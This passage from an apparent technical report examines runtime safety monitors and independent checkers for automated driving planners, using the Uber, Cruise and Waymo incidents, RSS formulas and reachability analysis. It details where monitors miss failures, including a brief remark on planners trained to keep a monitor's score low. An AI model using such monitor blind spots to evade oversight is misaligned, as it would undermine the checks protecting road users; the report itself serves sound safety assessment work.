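| **5.6 to 1.5 s** | Changed her classification, including to an unknown object and a bicyclist | Gradual slowing for the planned turn |
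| **1.5 s** | Planned to swerve around her, as if she were not moving | A sudden change of trajectory |
| **1.2 s** | Determined that a collision was imminent | A speed of about 40 mph and no hard braking |
| **0.2 s** | Alerted the safety driver | A gradual slowdown, with impact at 39 mph |

Each time the ADS reclassified the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. It treated unknown objects as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. The hazard therefore involved both misclassification and wrong prediction. According to the NTSB, the ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a monitor that only diagnosed broken components would not have raised an alert.

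At 20 m/s (about 45 mph), a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 2.2 seconds' warning to stop. To prevent the collision, an alarm therefore had to come between 5.6 and 2.2 seconds before impact. In that period the observable signals were those of a car slowing slightly for a turn, and an output-only monitor probably could not have distinguished them from the signals on an empty road. It might have detected the sudden change of trajectory 1.5 seconds before impact. Braking after that alarm could have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 23 mph, assuming the same delay and braking rate.

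An independent checker could probably have raised an alarm earlier. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's design switched them off while the ADS was driving. The NTSB concluded that this removed a layer of safety redundancy, though that finding does not establish that the Volvo system would have braked in time. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told investigators that its new software would have identified the pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If that is right, the sensor data contained enough information to brake that early, and the original software failed to use it.

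A latent monitor might have detected the unstable classifications, but so could a monitor that read the ADS's own object records. The ADS was already recording each object's class and predicted path in a form that engineers could read. A monitor with access to these records could have raised an alarm when one object changed class several times within a few seconds.

An earlier alarm would have helped only if the car had acted on it. Uber's ADS suppressed braking for one second after detecting an emergency while it checked the hazard, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. A car at 40 mph travels about 18 metres in that second. If a collision was then unavoidable at the permitted braking rate, the system alerted the driver and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

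#### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles. Cruise said in its recall filing with NHTSA the following month that its software had wrongly identified the impact as a side collision. The software therefore made the car try to pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

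The state, command and trajectory signals would have shown normal driving and then hard braking before the first impact. The car then stopped, and its next trajectory was a short, slow move towards the side of the road, which is a sensible plan after a minor side collision. This situation differed from a minor side collision because a person was under the car, and none of the three signals shows that.

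An output-only monitor could still have helped by keeping the car still after any sign of an impact until someone had checked it. The monitor could do this without needing the pedestrian's location, but it would also leave cars stopped in live traffic after harmless bumps. A person under the car might also have made it respond unusually to the throttle, but the monitor could have detected this only after the car began to move.

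To detect the hazard, an independent checker would have needed sensors that covered the area under and immediately around the car. A checker that only tested whether the road ahead was clear could have approved the manoeuvre. A latent monitor could have raised an alarm if the automated driving system still had information about a pedestrian who had been in front of the car and had not walked away.

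Pulling over is a common fallback, but in this case it caused further injury. If an alarm from any of the three monitors had triggered the same fallback, detecting the problem would not have prevented the dragging.

#### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

In Texas and Georgia, Waymo cars slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then continued too soon. According to Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, a car could yield to a bus, then determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and drive on to get out of the way. Waymo added that the sensors for detecting people remained fully functional.

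In these incidents the car had recognised the bus but applied the wrong rule. The vehicle state showed the car slowing or stopping. The car then followed an ordinary trajectory past the bus, much like the one after a stop sign. An output-only monitor could not have flagged that trajectory without also flagging many other cars moving off after a stop.

An independent checker that looked only for obstacles would usually have found a clear path too. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) cites one incident, described by the Austin school district, in which a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road. The checker might have raised an alarm then, but in the other incidents it would have had to recognise the signals and apply the law. The car had yielded to the bus, so the ADS's latents may have contained the relevant information,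 but a latent monitor trained only to predict collisions might not have used it.

Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the Austin district still counted five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made updates. On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles.

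A further incident, in Austin on 12 January 2026, happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence in its preliminary findings:

1. An unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading students. Its speed was zero.
2. The car asked a remote worker, "is this a school bus with active signals?" It remained stationary, so the vehicle state gave no hint of what the car was unsure about.
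3. The worker replied "No".
4. The car moved off and passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. State, command and trajectory would have shown an ordinary start.

The ADS had already stopped and requested help, as a good monitor should, but a remote worker gave the wrong answer. A latent monitor could have repeated the warning, but it would have prevented the violation only if the car had treated the warning as more reliable than the worker's answer. An independent checker that recognised the stop arms could also have prevented the violation. For this kind of failure, an authority also needs to know how often remote workers answer wrongly and whether the car checks their answers.

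The recall may not have solved the problem. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after the company said its remedy was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA had not yet determined why the later incidents happened.

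### Checking whether a missed object would make the plan unsafe

Some monitors deal with undetected objects directly. Most missed objects, such as a parked car far from the planned path, pose no danger, so a simple monitor that stopped the car whenever perception seemed to have missed something would often stop it unnecessarily. A missed pedestrian on the planned path would be dangerous.

*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARQ, a monitor built to distinguish these cases. SPARQ takes the scene as the ADS perceives it, the planned trajectory, and a separate perception monitor's estimate of the position and velocity of an object the ADS may have missed. It then classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. If the plan is unsafe, SPARQ searches a set of alternatives for a better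 one.

To create training examples, the researchers took recorded scenes from nuPlan and usually removed one road user. If there was nobody near the position they had chosen for the failure, they added a road user instead. A planner made plans without information about this road user, and the researchers then scored its plans in the complete scene using ranked rules. Avoiding collisions ranked highest, followed by staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

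The researchers compared SPARQ with methods that make worst-case assumptions. Two of these calculate everywhere the missed road user could go and reject any plan that enters that area. A third assumes that both the car and the missed road user move so as to cause a collision. For safety-critical plans, the results were:

| Method | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of critical plans caught |
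|---|---|---|
| **SPARQ** | 72% | 92% |
| **Reachable area, constant speed** | 35% | 92% |
| **Reachable area, changing speed** | 30% | 99% |
| **Both move towards a collision** | 23% | 94% |

SPARQ missed 8% of the critical plans, while the most cautious method missed 1%. But 70% of the cautious method's alarms were false, compared with 28% of SPARQ's. A regulator that cares most about undetected pedestrians might still prefer the cautious method if its fallback is gentle enough for frequent use. These figures come from scenes where the researchers inserted a failure. Missed objects are rarer in normal driving, so a smaller share of alarms would be correct there.

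SPARQ can also assess about 256 plans in 0.024 seconds and propose an alternative in another 0.006 seconds. This speed matters because, according to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a planner may not have time to find a new safe trajectory even after a monitor detects a failure.

For the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, SPARQ should classify the plan as critical if the perception monitor reports someone standing there. Without that report, SPARQ has no information about the pedestrian. The 92% figure therefore applies only after another monitor has detected the missed object, and in the test SPARQ received that object's actual state. If the perception monitor detected 60% of missed objects and located them perfectly, the two monitors together would catch about 55% of the critical plans.

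Comparing data from two sensors could reveal some of these hazards. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor that compares the objects one model finds in camera images with those another finds in lidar data. It checks only a region around the car, calculated from values such as the car's speed and steering angle. If the two lists of objects disagree within that region, the monitor can trigger a fallback. The researchers tested the method in a laboratory with a model car, but only qualitatively, so its detection rate on real roads is unknown. The monitor also can't detect an object that both models miss.

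SPARQ and the sensor comparison both need more than state, command and trajectory, but neither reads the planner's latents. An authority could therefore require protection against missed objects without requiring a latent monitor, but it would have to test the other hazards separately. In the school-bus incidents, for example, a monitor that looks for missed objects would have found none.

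## Checking a trajectory against an independent picture of the road

A carmaker can guard against many missed objects by giving an independent checker the power to reject the planner's trajectories. The checker compares each proposed trajectory with what its own sensors detect. The car follows the trajectory if it passes, and otherwise carries out a fallback that the checker has already tested. The planner can then be a large neural network that nobody knows how to verify, as long as engineers can verify the checker.

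The checker's picture of the road is much harder to verify than its calculations, which are short and follow known rules.

### The Simplex architecture

The idea is older than automated driving. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes Simplex, which lets operators replace control software while a plant is running, even if the new software contains errors. The standard protection at the time was to run copies of one program on several computers and take the majority result. This helps if a computer breaks, but not if the program has a design error, because every copy has the same one. Simplex instead combines programs that work differently and may give different outputs, as long as they all meet the safety requirements.

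In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting task. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange a list through an interface that stops it from adding, changing or deleting items. A short routine then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is always correct, even if a person did the first sort, so nobody needs to know how the fast program works.

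A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state that the simple controller can still handle. Sha gives the real example of the Boeing 777, whose complex main controller should keep the aircraft within the limits of a simpler secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

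Sha and colleagues left the controllers' internal states out of their requirements so that very different programs could meet them, but they assumed that the state of the controlled system is observable. Instruments can measure an aircraft's speed and attitude. For a car, the relevant state also includes any pedestrian in the road, so the assumption covers what the planner's perception may get wrong.

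Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, proposed a similar split for cars, called a monitor/actuator pair. The "actuator" is the complex software that drives, and the monitor is a simpler safety function that tests its behaviour. They argued that the complex algorithms remained very hard to certify, but that existing software safety methods could work if engineers designed the system around this split. They also recommended deliberately introducing errors, known as fault injection. A technical service could use this method to send a checker dangerous trajectories that the planner would rarely produce itself.

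### Dividing the integrity requirements

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electronics and software, grades safety requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. A manufacturer may divide one requirement between two components if they are sufficiently independent, which is called ASIL decomposition. The planner can then have a low rating or none, while the checker has the strict one. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument for a supervisor that monitors a planner unable to obtain a rating itself.

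An ASIL rating covers functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), written for the supplier Mobileye, separates this from the question of whether a fault-free car makes safe decisions, because a car with excellent functional safety can still crash. A checker rated level D should therefore perform its calculation reliably, but the rating does not establish that its detector recognises a crouching child. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers detections missed without a fault.

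### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A checker also needs a definition of a safe trajectory. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns five rules of careful driving into mathematics, such as not hitting someone from behind and taking care where visibility is limited. Its simplest formula gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one ahead:

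d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

Here v_r is the rear car's speed, v_f is the lead car's speed and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during the response time, and then brakes at b or more. The lead car brakes at B or less. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s², b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s².

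| Part of the formula | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| **Travel during the response time at the original speed** | 20 × 0.5 | 10 m |
| **Extra travel from accelerating** | ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 0.25 m |
| **Braking distance from 21 m/s** | 21² / (2 × 4) | 55.125 m |
| **Lead car's braking distance, subtracted** | 20² / (2 × 8) | −25 m |
| **Smallest safe gap** | | **40.375 m** |

If the gap falls below about 40.4 metres, the rear car must start braking within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the car ahead. The required braking is sufficient because every dangerous period starts from a gap that was just long enough. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a proof for this direction of travel in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and a method for producing code that keeps the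 proven properties.

The proof holds only for the chosen values. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 20 metres, and a rear car that started with a gap of 40.375 metres and accelerated during its response time would hit it at about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). Assuming harder braking by the lead car strengthens the guarantee but lengthens the required gap. At the extreme, the formula treats the lead car as a stationary object and requires 65.4 metres, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider incompatible with normal traffic. They argue that regulators should set these values. Regulators can do that without access to the planner.

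#### Removing the lead car from the list

The checker applies the formula to each object on its list and enforces the strictest resulting limit. If the list is empty, it enforces no limit.

> **Example: A lead car that the checker does not detect**
>
> One car follows another at a distance of 30 metres, both travelling at 20 m/s. When the lead car is on the checker's list, the checker finds that the gap is shorter than the required 40.4 metres and orders the rear car to brake. If the lead car is missing from the list and everything else is the same, the checker has no gap to check. It therefore passes the planned trajectory, even if that trajectory has the rear car accelerating towards the lead car 30 metres ahead.

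In this example, the theorem prover would find no error in the formula or the code, because both are correct. However, the premise that the list is complete is false.

The same applies to the pedestrian 25 metres ahead of a car driving at 10 m/s. With the values above and a lead speed of zero, the safe gap is 20.4 metres. If the checker has detected the pedestrian, then after slightly less than half a second it rejects the plan to continue at constant speed, in time for the car to stop. Otherwise, it accepts the plan until the car hits the pedestrian.

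### Verifying a plan against everything that could happen

RSS uses a formula for each type of encounter. Reachability analysis instead calculates all the places another road user could occupy at each moment, called the reachable set, and compares them with the planned trajectory. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) tested this approach in drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. The method guarantees safety if the space the car occupies never overlaps the space others could occupy, but only for the uncertainties and behaviours in the model.

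> **Example: A pedestrian at the kerb**
>
> A car 4.5 metres long drives at 10 m/s. A pedestrian stands 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side of the strip the car will cover. The front of the car reaches the pedestrian's position after 1 second and the rear passes it after 1.45 seconds. If the checker uses a maximum pedestrian speed of 2 m/s, the pedestrian can cover at most 2.9 metres in 1.45 seconds, so the plan passes. If it uses 3 m/s, the pedestrian could reach the car's side after 1 second, so the plan fails.

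The guarantee therefore covers only the permitted behaviours. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* defines "legal safety" as never causing an accident while other road users do anything that traffic rules allow. Limiting them to legal behaviour keeps the reachable sets from filling the whole road, but the definition does not cover a driver who runs a red light.

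To verify only the planned trajectory would not be enough, because the next plan might fail. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes how a car can always keep a safe option:

1. The car starts in a safe state with a fallback that the checker has verified.
2. At each step, the planner looks for a better plan. The checker accepts it only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, wherever the other road users could be by then.
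3. If no plan meets this condition, the car follows the fallback from the previous step.

The fallback must also end in a safe state. In *SanDRA* (2025), where a large language model makes the driving decisions, fallbacks lead to an "invariably safe state", one that remains safe indefinitely. The verification does not depend on how the language model reached its decision, just as Sha's sorting check does not depend on how the fast program works.

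The checker has to finish its calculation in time, which is harder on a busy street than on an empty road. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, by Gruber and Althoff, describes a method that starts with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer and refines it while time remains. A car with this kind of checker might stop unnecessarily in a crowd because the calculation ran out of time, so a test on quiet roads would understate how often it does so.

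### Gaps between valid trajectories

A trajectory can be safe when the checker approves it and out of date a second later. If the planner then stops sending trajectories, a checker that only tests each new one has nothing to reject. At 20 m/s, a car travels 20 metres during a one-second gap.

Moller and colleagues addressed this with a time limit. Their supervisor records when the last valid trajectory arrived and issues a negative verdict if the next one takes too long. They cite a benchmark of 100 milliseconds for an automated vehicle's response, compared with 700 to 1,500 milliseconds for people. The supervisor runs on its own processor and treats the driving software as a black box. It also checks whether the car could physically follow the trajectory, using limits on acceleration, curvature and yaw rate (how quickly the car turns).

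Checking one trajectory took 1.100 milliseconds on average on the embedded processor and never more than 1.202. On a desktop computer, the average was 0.174 milliseconds, but the slowest check took 1.529. The embedded processor suits a safety function better because its checking time varies little. These figures exclude the delay in delivering messages from the planner, which fluctuated and sometimes increased under heavy load.

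The supervisor was tested on prerecorded trajectories with artificial gaps inserted between them. It detected and logged the gaps, but nothing reacted because the fallback did not exist yet. The experiment is therefore evidence that a small, predictable processor can do these checks quickly, but it provides no evidence about whether they prevent collisions.

The supervisor did not check for obstacles either. Its design allows for a list of objects, but the list would come from the driving software that the supervisor is meant to check. A trajectory that runs straight through an undetected pedestrian at 10 m/s meets every limit on acceleration and curvature. Although the supervisor as built runs on separate hardware, it has no independent picture of the road, so an authority should classify it with output-only monitors.

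### What the proof covers

A verified checker of this kind supports the claim that the trajectories it accepts will not cause a collision if the sensing is accurate, other road users behave as modelled and the fallback works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not claim that the car will avoid every collision, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway, with traffic on all sides, has no manoeuvre that would protect it from everyone else.

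#### Sensing

The checker can allow for known measurement errors. If its distance readings may be wrong by up to one metre, adding a metre to the required gap is enough, but a margin does not help when an object is missing from the list.

A designer can reduce this problem by making the checker treat any area as blocked until its sensors confirm that it is empty. A missing measurement then leads to a stop instead of an approved trajectory. The checker can still fail if its sensors wrongly report an occupied area as empty, and spray or poor reflections could cause many needless stops.

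RSS partly covers hidden areas. The car must assume that an unseen road user may be there, but it may also assume that they move at a reasonable speed. For example, it may assume a limit on how fast a child behind a parked van enters its path. If the child runs faster than that, the car can comply fully with RSS and still hit them.

#### Behaviour

An authority can read the assumptions about other road users and compare them with recorded traffic. It might find that in one of every 10,000 emergency stops, the lead car brakes harder than the checker assumes. The manufacturer would then have to change the assumed value or justify the remaining risk. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses monitors derived from the formal model to measure how well simulated driving agrees with that model, and the same comparison would be useful on real roads.

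The checker also needs its own predictions of what other road users will do. Xiong and colleagues point out that online verification relies on accurate predictions, and that an end-to-end planner does not guarantee them. Their hand-written rule used the planner's own predictions. It was precise when those predictions overlapped the plan, but the large majority of samples had no overlap, and the rule could not rank them.

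#### Fallback

The step-by-step argument fails if the car cannot carry out its fallback. On ice, a car may be unable to brake at the 4 m/s² in the formula, and if the checker uses the value for a dry road, it will accept gaps that are too short. A fallback can also be wrong for the situation, as when the Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Stopping in a live lane counts as safe only if we assume that other drivers will avoid the car.

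### What independence requires

A checker helps with missed objects only if it detects some that the planner misses. Even a checker built as a separate component can miss the same pedestrian as the planner. *Enhance Planning with Physics-informed Safety Controller for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, tests a design with this weakness, FusionAssurance, in simulation. One neural network produces both the planned waypoints and a map of obstacles, and a separate safety controller steers away from each obstacle on the map. The controller can correct a bad plan around a detected car, but it won't respond to a pedestrian the network misses.

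An independent picture of the road first requires separate sensors, and they should be of different types. Low sun may blind two cameras behind the same windscreen at once, so a second camera protects mainly against a broken part. Radar and lidar fail for different reasons than cameras do, although heavy snow can affect several types of sensor at once.

The software that interprets the sensor data must also be separate. If both components use the same program to align their sensors, one error in that program can shift every object sideways in both pictures of the road. The checker also needs its own processor time and protected memory. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always runs on time.

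Shared training data are easier to overlook than shared sensors or software. A manufacturer might train a camera detector for the planner and a lidar detector for the checker on the same recorded drives, with the same labels. If the labels left out pedestrians in wheelchairs, both detectors might learn to ignore them, even though their sensors and software are entirely different.

A design review can identify components that the planner and checker share, but measuring how often the two fail together requires a test. Suppose a test includes 100,000 pedestrians, of whom the planner's perception misses 200 and the checker misses 300. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian less than once per test on average. If both miss the same 40 pedestrians, the checker detects 99.7% of all pedestrians but only 80% of those the planner misses. The manufacturer should report the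 80%, because the checker's purpose is to catch what the planner misses.

The test also needs a third source of information about what was in the road, because comparing the planner's and checker's recordings reveals objects that only one of them missed, but not those that both missed. This source can be data from additional sensors, labeled by people, or staged tests in which the assessor knows where the dummy is.

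### What companies claim

In Mobileye's 2017 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that redundant types of sensing ensure that at least two independent subsystems can detect any one object. This is the company's description of its design, and it does not establish how often both subsystems fail together in traffic.

The independence claim matters because Mobileye also states that its approach can reach a fatality rate of one in a billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. A simple calculation shows how independence could reduce the testing needed. If a subsystem has no dangerous miss in 100,000 hours, its true rate is below about 3 in 100,000 hours with 95% confidence. Two fully independent subsystems at that rate would both fail in the same hour about 0.9 times in a billion hours. If even 1% of one subsystem's misses had a cause that made the other miss too, the rate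 of joint failures would be over 300 times higher. A 100,000-hour test that counted each subsystem's misses separately could not rule that out.

Waymo describes its onboard checking layer as independent, but this is likewise a company claim. A manufacturer making such a claim in an application should list everything the planner and checker share, and give the checker's detection rate for objects the planner missed. Without that rate, an authority cannot tell whether the checker tends to miss the same objects as the planner.

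### Where the burden of proof moves

When the checker can detect a hazard, an authority has less need to examine the planner's latents. If a trajectory would hit a detected car, the checker rejects it whether the cause was poor training, an unfamiliar scene or a software bug. The assessor can test this by replacing the planner with a program that sends dangerous trajectories. The authority still needs other evidence that the planner follows rules the checker does not contain, such as those for school buses.

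The manufacturer then has to prove that the checker's perception is good enough. This can be easier than proving it for the planner, because a checker often needs only to detect that something solid is in the way. In the Uber crash, a checker that treated the pedestrian simply as an obstacle could have avoided the errors that arose when the system changed its classification of her. However, such a checker may also brake for a plastic bag.

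Some rules require more detailed perception. *Runtime Monitoring Approach to Safeguard Behavior of Autonomous Vehicles at Traffic Lights* (Aniculaesei and Elhajji, 2025) describes a monitor that checks whether a car should stop or continue when a light turns amber. In simulation, it reacted within 40 to 65 milliseconds and detected every relevant light within 76 metres, but closer than 25 metres it had difficulty distinguishing the relevant light from others next to it. The detection range also limits the speed at which the monitor is useful. With a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², a car can stop within 76 metres only if it is travelling at about 82 km/h or less.

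A checker that uses a neural network for perception also has latents, which raises a smaller version of the question of assessor access. An authority can first ask for behavioural evidence. As with other monitors, showing that the checker meets a 1% limit on misses requires 299 independent cases without a miss, and each case must involve an object that the planner missed. If the manufacturer cannot collect enough cases, the latents of the checker's detector may be more useful to the assessor than the planner's. The checker can correct a planner that overlooks a pedestrian, but the car may have no other protection if the checker overlooks the same pedestrian.

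## Changes that invalidate a monitor's test results

If a monitor catches 299 planner failures without a miss, the result supports a 1% upper limit on its miss rate only for the planner, roads and weather in that test. This is true whether the monitor reads the planner's outputs or its internal representations. The limit may no longer hold when the car moves to a new city, when it follows plans that researchers have tested only on recordings, when the planner is updated, or when engineers train the planner to keep the monitor's score low. The monitor's software can stay the same in all four cases, so regulators would not find the problem in a log of changes to it.

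### New places, weather and traffic

An overall miss rate is an average, so it changes with the mix of conditions. Suppose a monitor misses 4% of planner failures in dry daylight and 40% on rainy nights. If rainy nights account for 5% of the failures in the test, the overall miss rate is 5.8%. In a city where they account for 40%, the same monitor misses 18.4%. A manufacturer that has measured the two rates separately can calculate the new overall rate in advance.

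A monitor's test results may not hold in conditions that were absent from the test. An output-only monitor may not detect distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it later receives. Suppose that when a car drives straight at 10 m/s, one frame in 10,000 comes just before a failure, and the monitor has learned to give all frames of this kind a risk of 0.0001. In fog the planner detects pedestrians later, and the true figure rises to one in 500. The state, command and trajectory contain no record of the fog, so the score stays the same and is now 20 times too low. The alarm rate doesn't change either, so a steady alarm rate in a new city is not evidence that the monitor still works.

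A latent monitor is more likely to respond to the fog, because fog changes the camera images and probably the latents too. But if the monitor was trained on latents recorded in clear weather, it may misclassify the new values and raise too many alarms or too few.

Mahato and Ren measured this effect for OpenVLA, the robot-arm model. They trained latent monitors on runs in which a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, which reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Then they shifted the image sideways or up and down instead, without retraining the monitors. The table shows how well two monitors identified the moments before a failure:

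| Monitor | AUROC, covered image | AUROC, shifted image | Precision–recall area, covered image | Precision–recall area, shifted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on labelled moments** | 0.972 | 0.689 | 0.352 | 0.062 |
| **Average difference between failed and successful runs** | 0.654 | 0.635 | 0.057 | 0.051 |

The trained monitor lost most of its advantage over the simpler one, as measured by both average precision and the closely related area under the precision–recall curve. A real move could have a larger effect, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed.

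Mahato and Ren also changed the colours of the image, but this caused no failures in 100 runs, so they could not calculate an AUROC. An applicant might have the same problem in a new city. If the planner never fails during the test, the applicant cannot estimate the monitor's miss rate there.

Driving data show similar differences between places. A manufacturer that calibrated one version of Chang and Ahmed's method for certifying trajectories using only Pittsburgh data would have had a safety correction 2.55 metres too small for Singapore.

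A separate detector for unfamiliar camera images may solve only part of the problem. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that monitors of a network's inputs work well for obvious anomalies but less well for subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions.

A better test would require the manufacturer to leave one city or type of weather out of the monitor's training and calibration, then measure both error rates in that condition with the threshold fixed. To support a 5% limit on misses, the manufacturer would need to show that the monitor caught all of 59 independent planner failures in the withheld condition. Repeating the test with other conditions would show how much performance a monitor typically loses in a new one. If the worst result were a miss rate of 20%, the authority could assume a similar rate for the next city until it had local data, or restrict the ODD to conditions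 already tested.

After launch, the operator can look for failures that the monitor missed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed safety performance indicators that include both crashes and near misses. On a driving dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832. If close approaches without an alarm were more common in the new city than in the old one, the authority would have a reason to investigate before the first serious crash.

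### From recorded driving to closed-loop driving

In an open-loop test, the planner runs on a recording of a human's drive, so the next camera image comes from where the human went, whatever the planner chose. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated car follows the plan, so each error affects what the planner sees next.

> **Example: A small drift**
>
> A planner produces a new path every half second, and each path moves the car 0.2 metres too far left before the next one arrives. When the planner is tested on a recording, every new frame returns the car to the human driver's position, so the error never exceeds 0.2 metres. On the road, the errors add up. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so it reaches the lane marking after four plans, or two seconds.

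The monitor's inputs also change once the planner is in control. In a recording, the vehicle state describes a car driven by a human. Now it depends on the planner's earlier decisions, and the monitor may have no examples of a car that has drifted towards the next lane. Open-loop tests can also be too strict, because a planner may choose a different path from the human driver and still drive safely.

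*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with the same prediction error on recordings could differ greatly in how well they drove. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that the ranking of two planners on the nuPlan dataset reversed when they controlled the simulated car. A small network that received the centre line of the route and the car's own motion, but no information about other road users, scored 86 out of 100 on recordings and 54 when it controlled the car. A rule-based planner scored 42 on recordings and 92 in control.

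VAD shows the same pattern on Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark that Liang and colleagues later used. In the results published in *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), VAD had an average error of 0.91 metres on recordings and successfully completed 15% of the routes. Another planner, TCP-traj, had an error of 1.70 metres but completed 30%. Newer planners complete far more routes, but this comparison is still a reason not to define failure by error on recordings, because a monitor that predicts this error accurately may be predicting something only loosely related to crashes.

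The main public benchmarks test different parts of the loop:

| Benchmark | What the planner receives | What happens after it plans |
|---|---|---|
| **nuPlan** | The correct positions of nearby road users | The simulated car follows the plan, while other cars repeat their recorded movements or follow a simple driver model |
| **NAVSIM** | Real camera images | A simulator follows the plan for four seconds, without new images or reactions from other road users |
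| **Bench2Drive** | Computer-generated camera images | The simulated car drives 220 short routes covering 44 types of situation |

None of nuPlan, NAVSIM and Bench2Drive is enough to test a monitor for an end-to-end planner. nuPlan gives the planner a correct list of road users, so it cannot reproduce an undetected pedestrian. NAVSIM uses real images but ends before errors can build up over several plans. Bench2Drive covers the full loop, but only with artificial images, which may cause different perception errors from real ones. Xiong and colleagues' braking simulation, which uses recreated camera images, comes closer to what an assessor needs, but every scenario in it was an emergency.

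Closed-loop testing also makes misses harder to count. If the monitor stops the car and no collision follows, nobody knows whether there would have been one. An authority could require the manufacturer to run every simulated scenario twice from the same starting conditions, with the monitor's fallback switched off and then on. With 1,000 scenarios, the results might be:

| | Collision with fallback on | No collision with fallback on |
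|---|---|---|
| **Collision with fallback off** | 15 | 45 |
| **No collision with fallback off** | 5 | 935 |

The monitor prevented 45 of 60 collisions, or 75%, but its interventions caused five others. A test on recordings could not have found those five, because they happened only after the car braked. The test scenarios should include ordinary driving as well as emergencies, or the results will underestimate the harm from needless stops.

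### A new version of the planner

Manufacturers retrain planners regularly to add data or correct mistakes. An update that reduces planner failures can still make the car less safe if the remaining failures are harder for the monitor to detect.

> **Example: A retrained planner fails less often, but its monitor misses more failures**
>
> A planner fails 100 times per million kilometres. In 80 of these cases the trajectory changes abruptly, and an output-only monitor raises an alarm. It misses the other 20. Engineers then retrain the planner. It now produces smoother trajectories and fails only 50 times over the same distance. Just 15 of those failures involve an abrupt change, so the monitor misses 35, which is 75% more than before.

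A monitor's miss rate can depend heavily on the planner. On Bench2Drive, the monitor based on changes in the plan missed just over a quarter of VAD's failures but about half of DriveTransformer's. These planners have different designs, so routine retraining would probably have a smaller effect, but a manufacturer still can't assume that the miss rate will stay the same.

Retraining a planner can also change what a latent monitor's inputs mean, because latents have no fixed meaning and two versions of a planner can produce the same trajectory from differently arranged latents. The inputs of an output-only monitor keep their meaning, since a speed in metres per second is still a speed after the update.

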